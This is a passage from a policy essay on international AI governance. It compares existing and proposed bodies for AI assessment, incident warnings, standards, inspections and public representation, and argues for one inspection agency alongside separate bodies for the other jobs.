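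China could take part in some of the network's work without joining it. Because the pilot used an open model, a Chinese laboratory could repeat it on its own computers and publish the scores. The network and the Chinese institutions could then compare methods without sharing secret questions or private models. Western specialists already work with Chinese institutes on reports, including the World Internet Conference's 2026 study, which had a co-lead from the University of Cambridge.

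### The candidates compared

| Body | Do adversaries sit in it? | Role for the public | What it can compel | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Experts from both the US and China, serving personally | None in its decisions | Nothing | Months |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Open to all states | Civil society can contribute | Nothing | Yearly meetings |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and Russia, but not the US | No vote | Little so far | Untested |
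| US–China incident channel | Both | None | Nothing in the published texts | Minutes or hours, if staffed |
| AI testing network | The US, but not China | None in its decisions | Nothing | Months for each test |
| IAEA | The US, China and Russia | None | Inspections that states have accepted | Days to inspect, months or years to enforce |
| ICAO | The US, China and Russia | None | Little; members can restrict airlines | About two years for a standard |
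| CERN | No; the US and China only cooperate with it | None | Members' contributions | Years |
| ICANN | Yes, as advisers | Users choose one director | Contract terms for domain companies | Months or years |
| ILO | The US, China and Russia | Employers and workers hold half the votes | Consideration of conventions, replies to complaints | Years |
| Proposed International AI Organization | It would need both leading powers | Not central to the plan | Lost trade for uncertified countries | Probably years |
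| Proposed AI conference on ILO lines | It would invite all states | A quarter of the votes | Consideration of its rules | Years |

No existing body includes both AI powers, gives the public a real vote, has strong authority and acts quickly. Some of these qualities conflict. The incident channel can be fast because only two governments use it, and the ILO is slow partly because so many people have a vote.

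### One agency or several linked bodies

A single agency could offer benefits in exchange for inspections, as the IAEA does. Its researchers could tell its inspectors what to look for. A small country with three AI specialists could keep up with one agency much more easily than with seven, and companies would have one definition of an incident instead of several. Having separate bodies lets governments take each dispute to whichever forum suits them.

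Dividing the work among several bodies lets each have the members, speed and secrecy its job needs. China can take part in one and stay out of another, and governments can start with the bodies they already have. A dispute over inspections also need not stop warnings, which matters because powerful countries do leave international bodies. When the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, it distanced itself from the organization's vaccine work as well as its disease alerts.

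Suppose any body has a 20% chance of losing a major power as a member within ten years. If one agency does all the work, there is a 20% chance that all of it is disrupted at once. If five independent bodies split the work, that chance falls to 0.03%, although there is a 67% chance that at least one of them is disrupted. However, some jobs depend on others. If inspectors can work only with standards from a separate body, the chance that both bodies keep their major powers is 64%, compared with 80% for a single agency that does both jobs.

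Governments should have one agency set inspection standards and carry out the inspections, and keep warnings, scientific assessment and public representation outside it. A separate fund could pay benefits only to countries in good standing with the inspectors. The ozone treaty's fund worked in much the same way, as part of a larger agreement.

| Job | Most promising home | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
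| Assessing evidence | UN Scientific Panel | Access to companies' unpublished results |
| Passing warnings | US–China channel, then a wider system | Staff, triggers and domestic reporting |
| Setting standards | Testing network for methods, a new agency for rules | China in the network |
| Inspecting | The same new agency | Consent from the two leading powers |
| Joint research | Short projects using open models | A computing site that both sides trust |
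| Sharing benefits | A fund and a reserve of computing time | Donors |
| Hearing the public | A conference on ILO lines | Independent citizens from every country |

The wider warning system could borrow from public health and nuclear safety. Mengesha points to the deadlines in the International Health Regulations and to the IAEA's standard classification of incidents, which lets officials understand a report without arguing over terms in an emergency. Under the health rules, a government has 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report a serious one. The rules did not prevent delays at the start of the COVID pandemic, because the World Health Organization still depended on what China told it. AI warnings would similarly depend on what governments disclosed, and many governments would have little to pass on. Of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's study, fewer than 30%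 had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Both designs also need a clear counterpart in each government. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists nine American agencies and offices that help govern frontier AI, none of them clearly in charge of evaluating models. China has a similar number, and none of them clearly has that authority either. Until each government names an evaluator, an international inspector or a foreign official with an urgent warning may not know whom to call.
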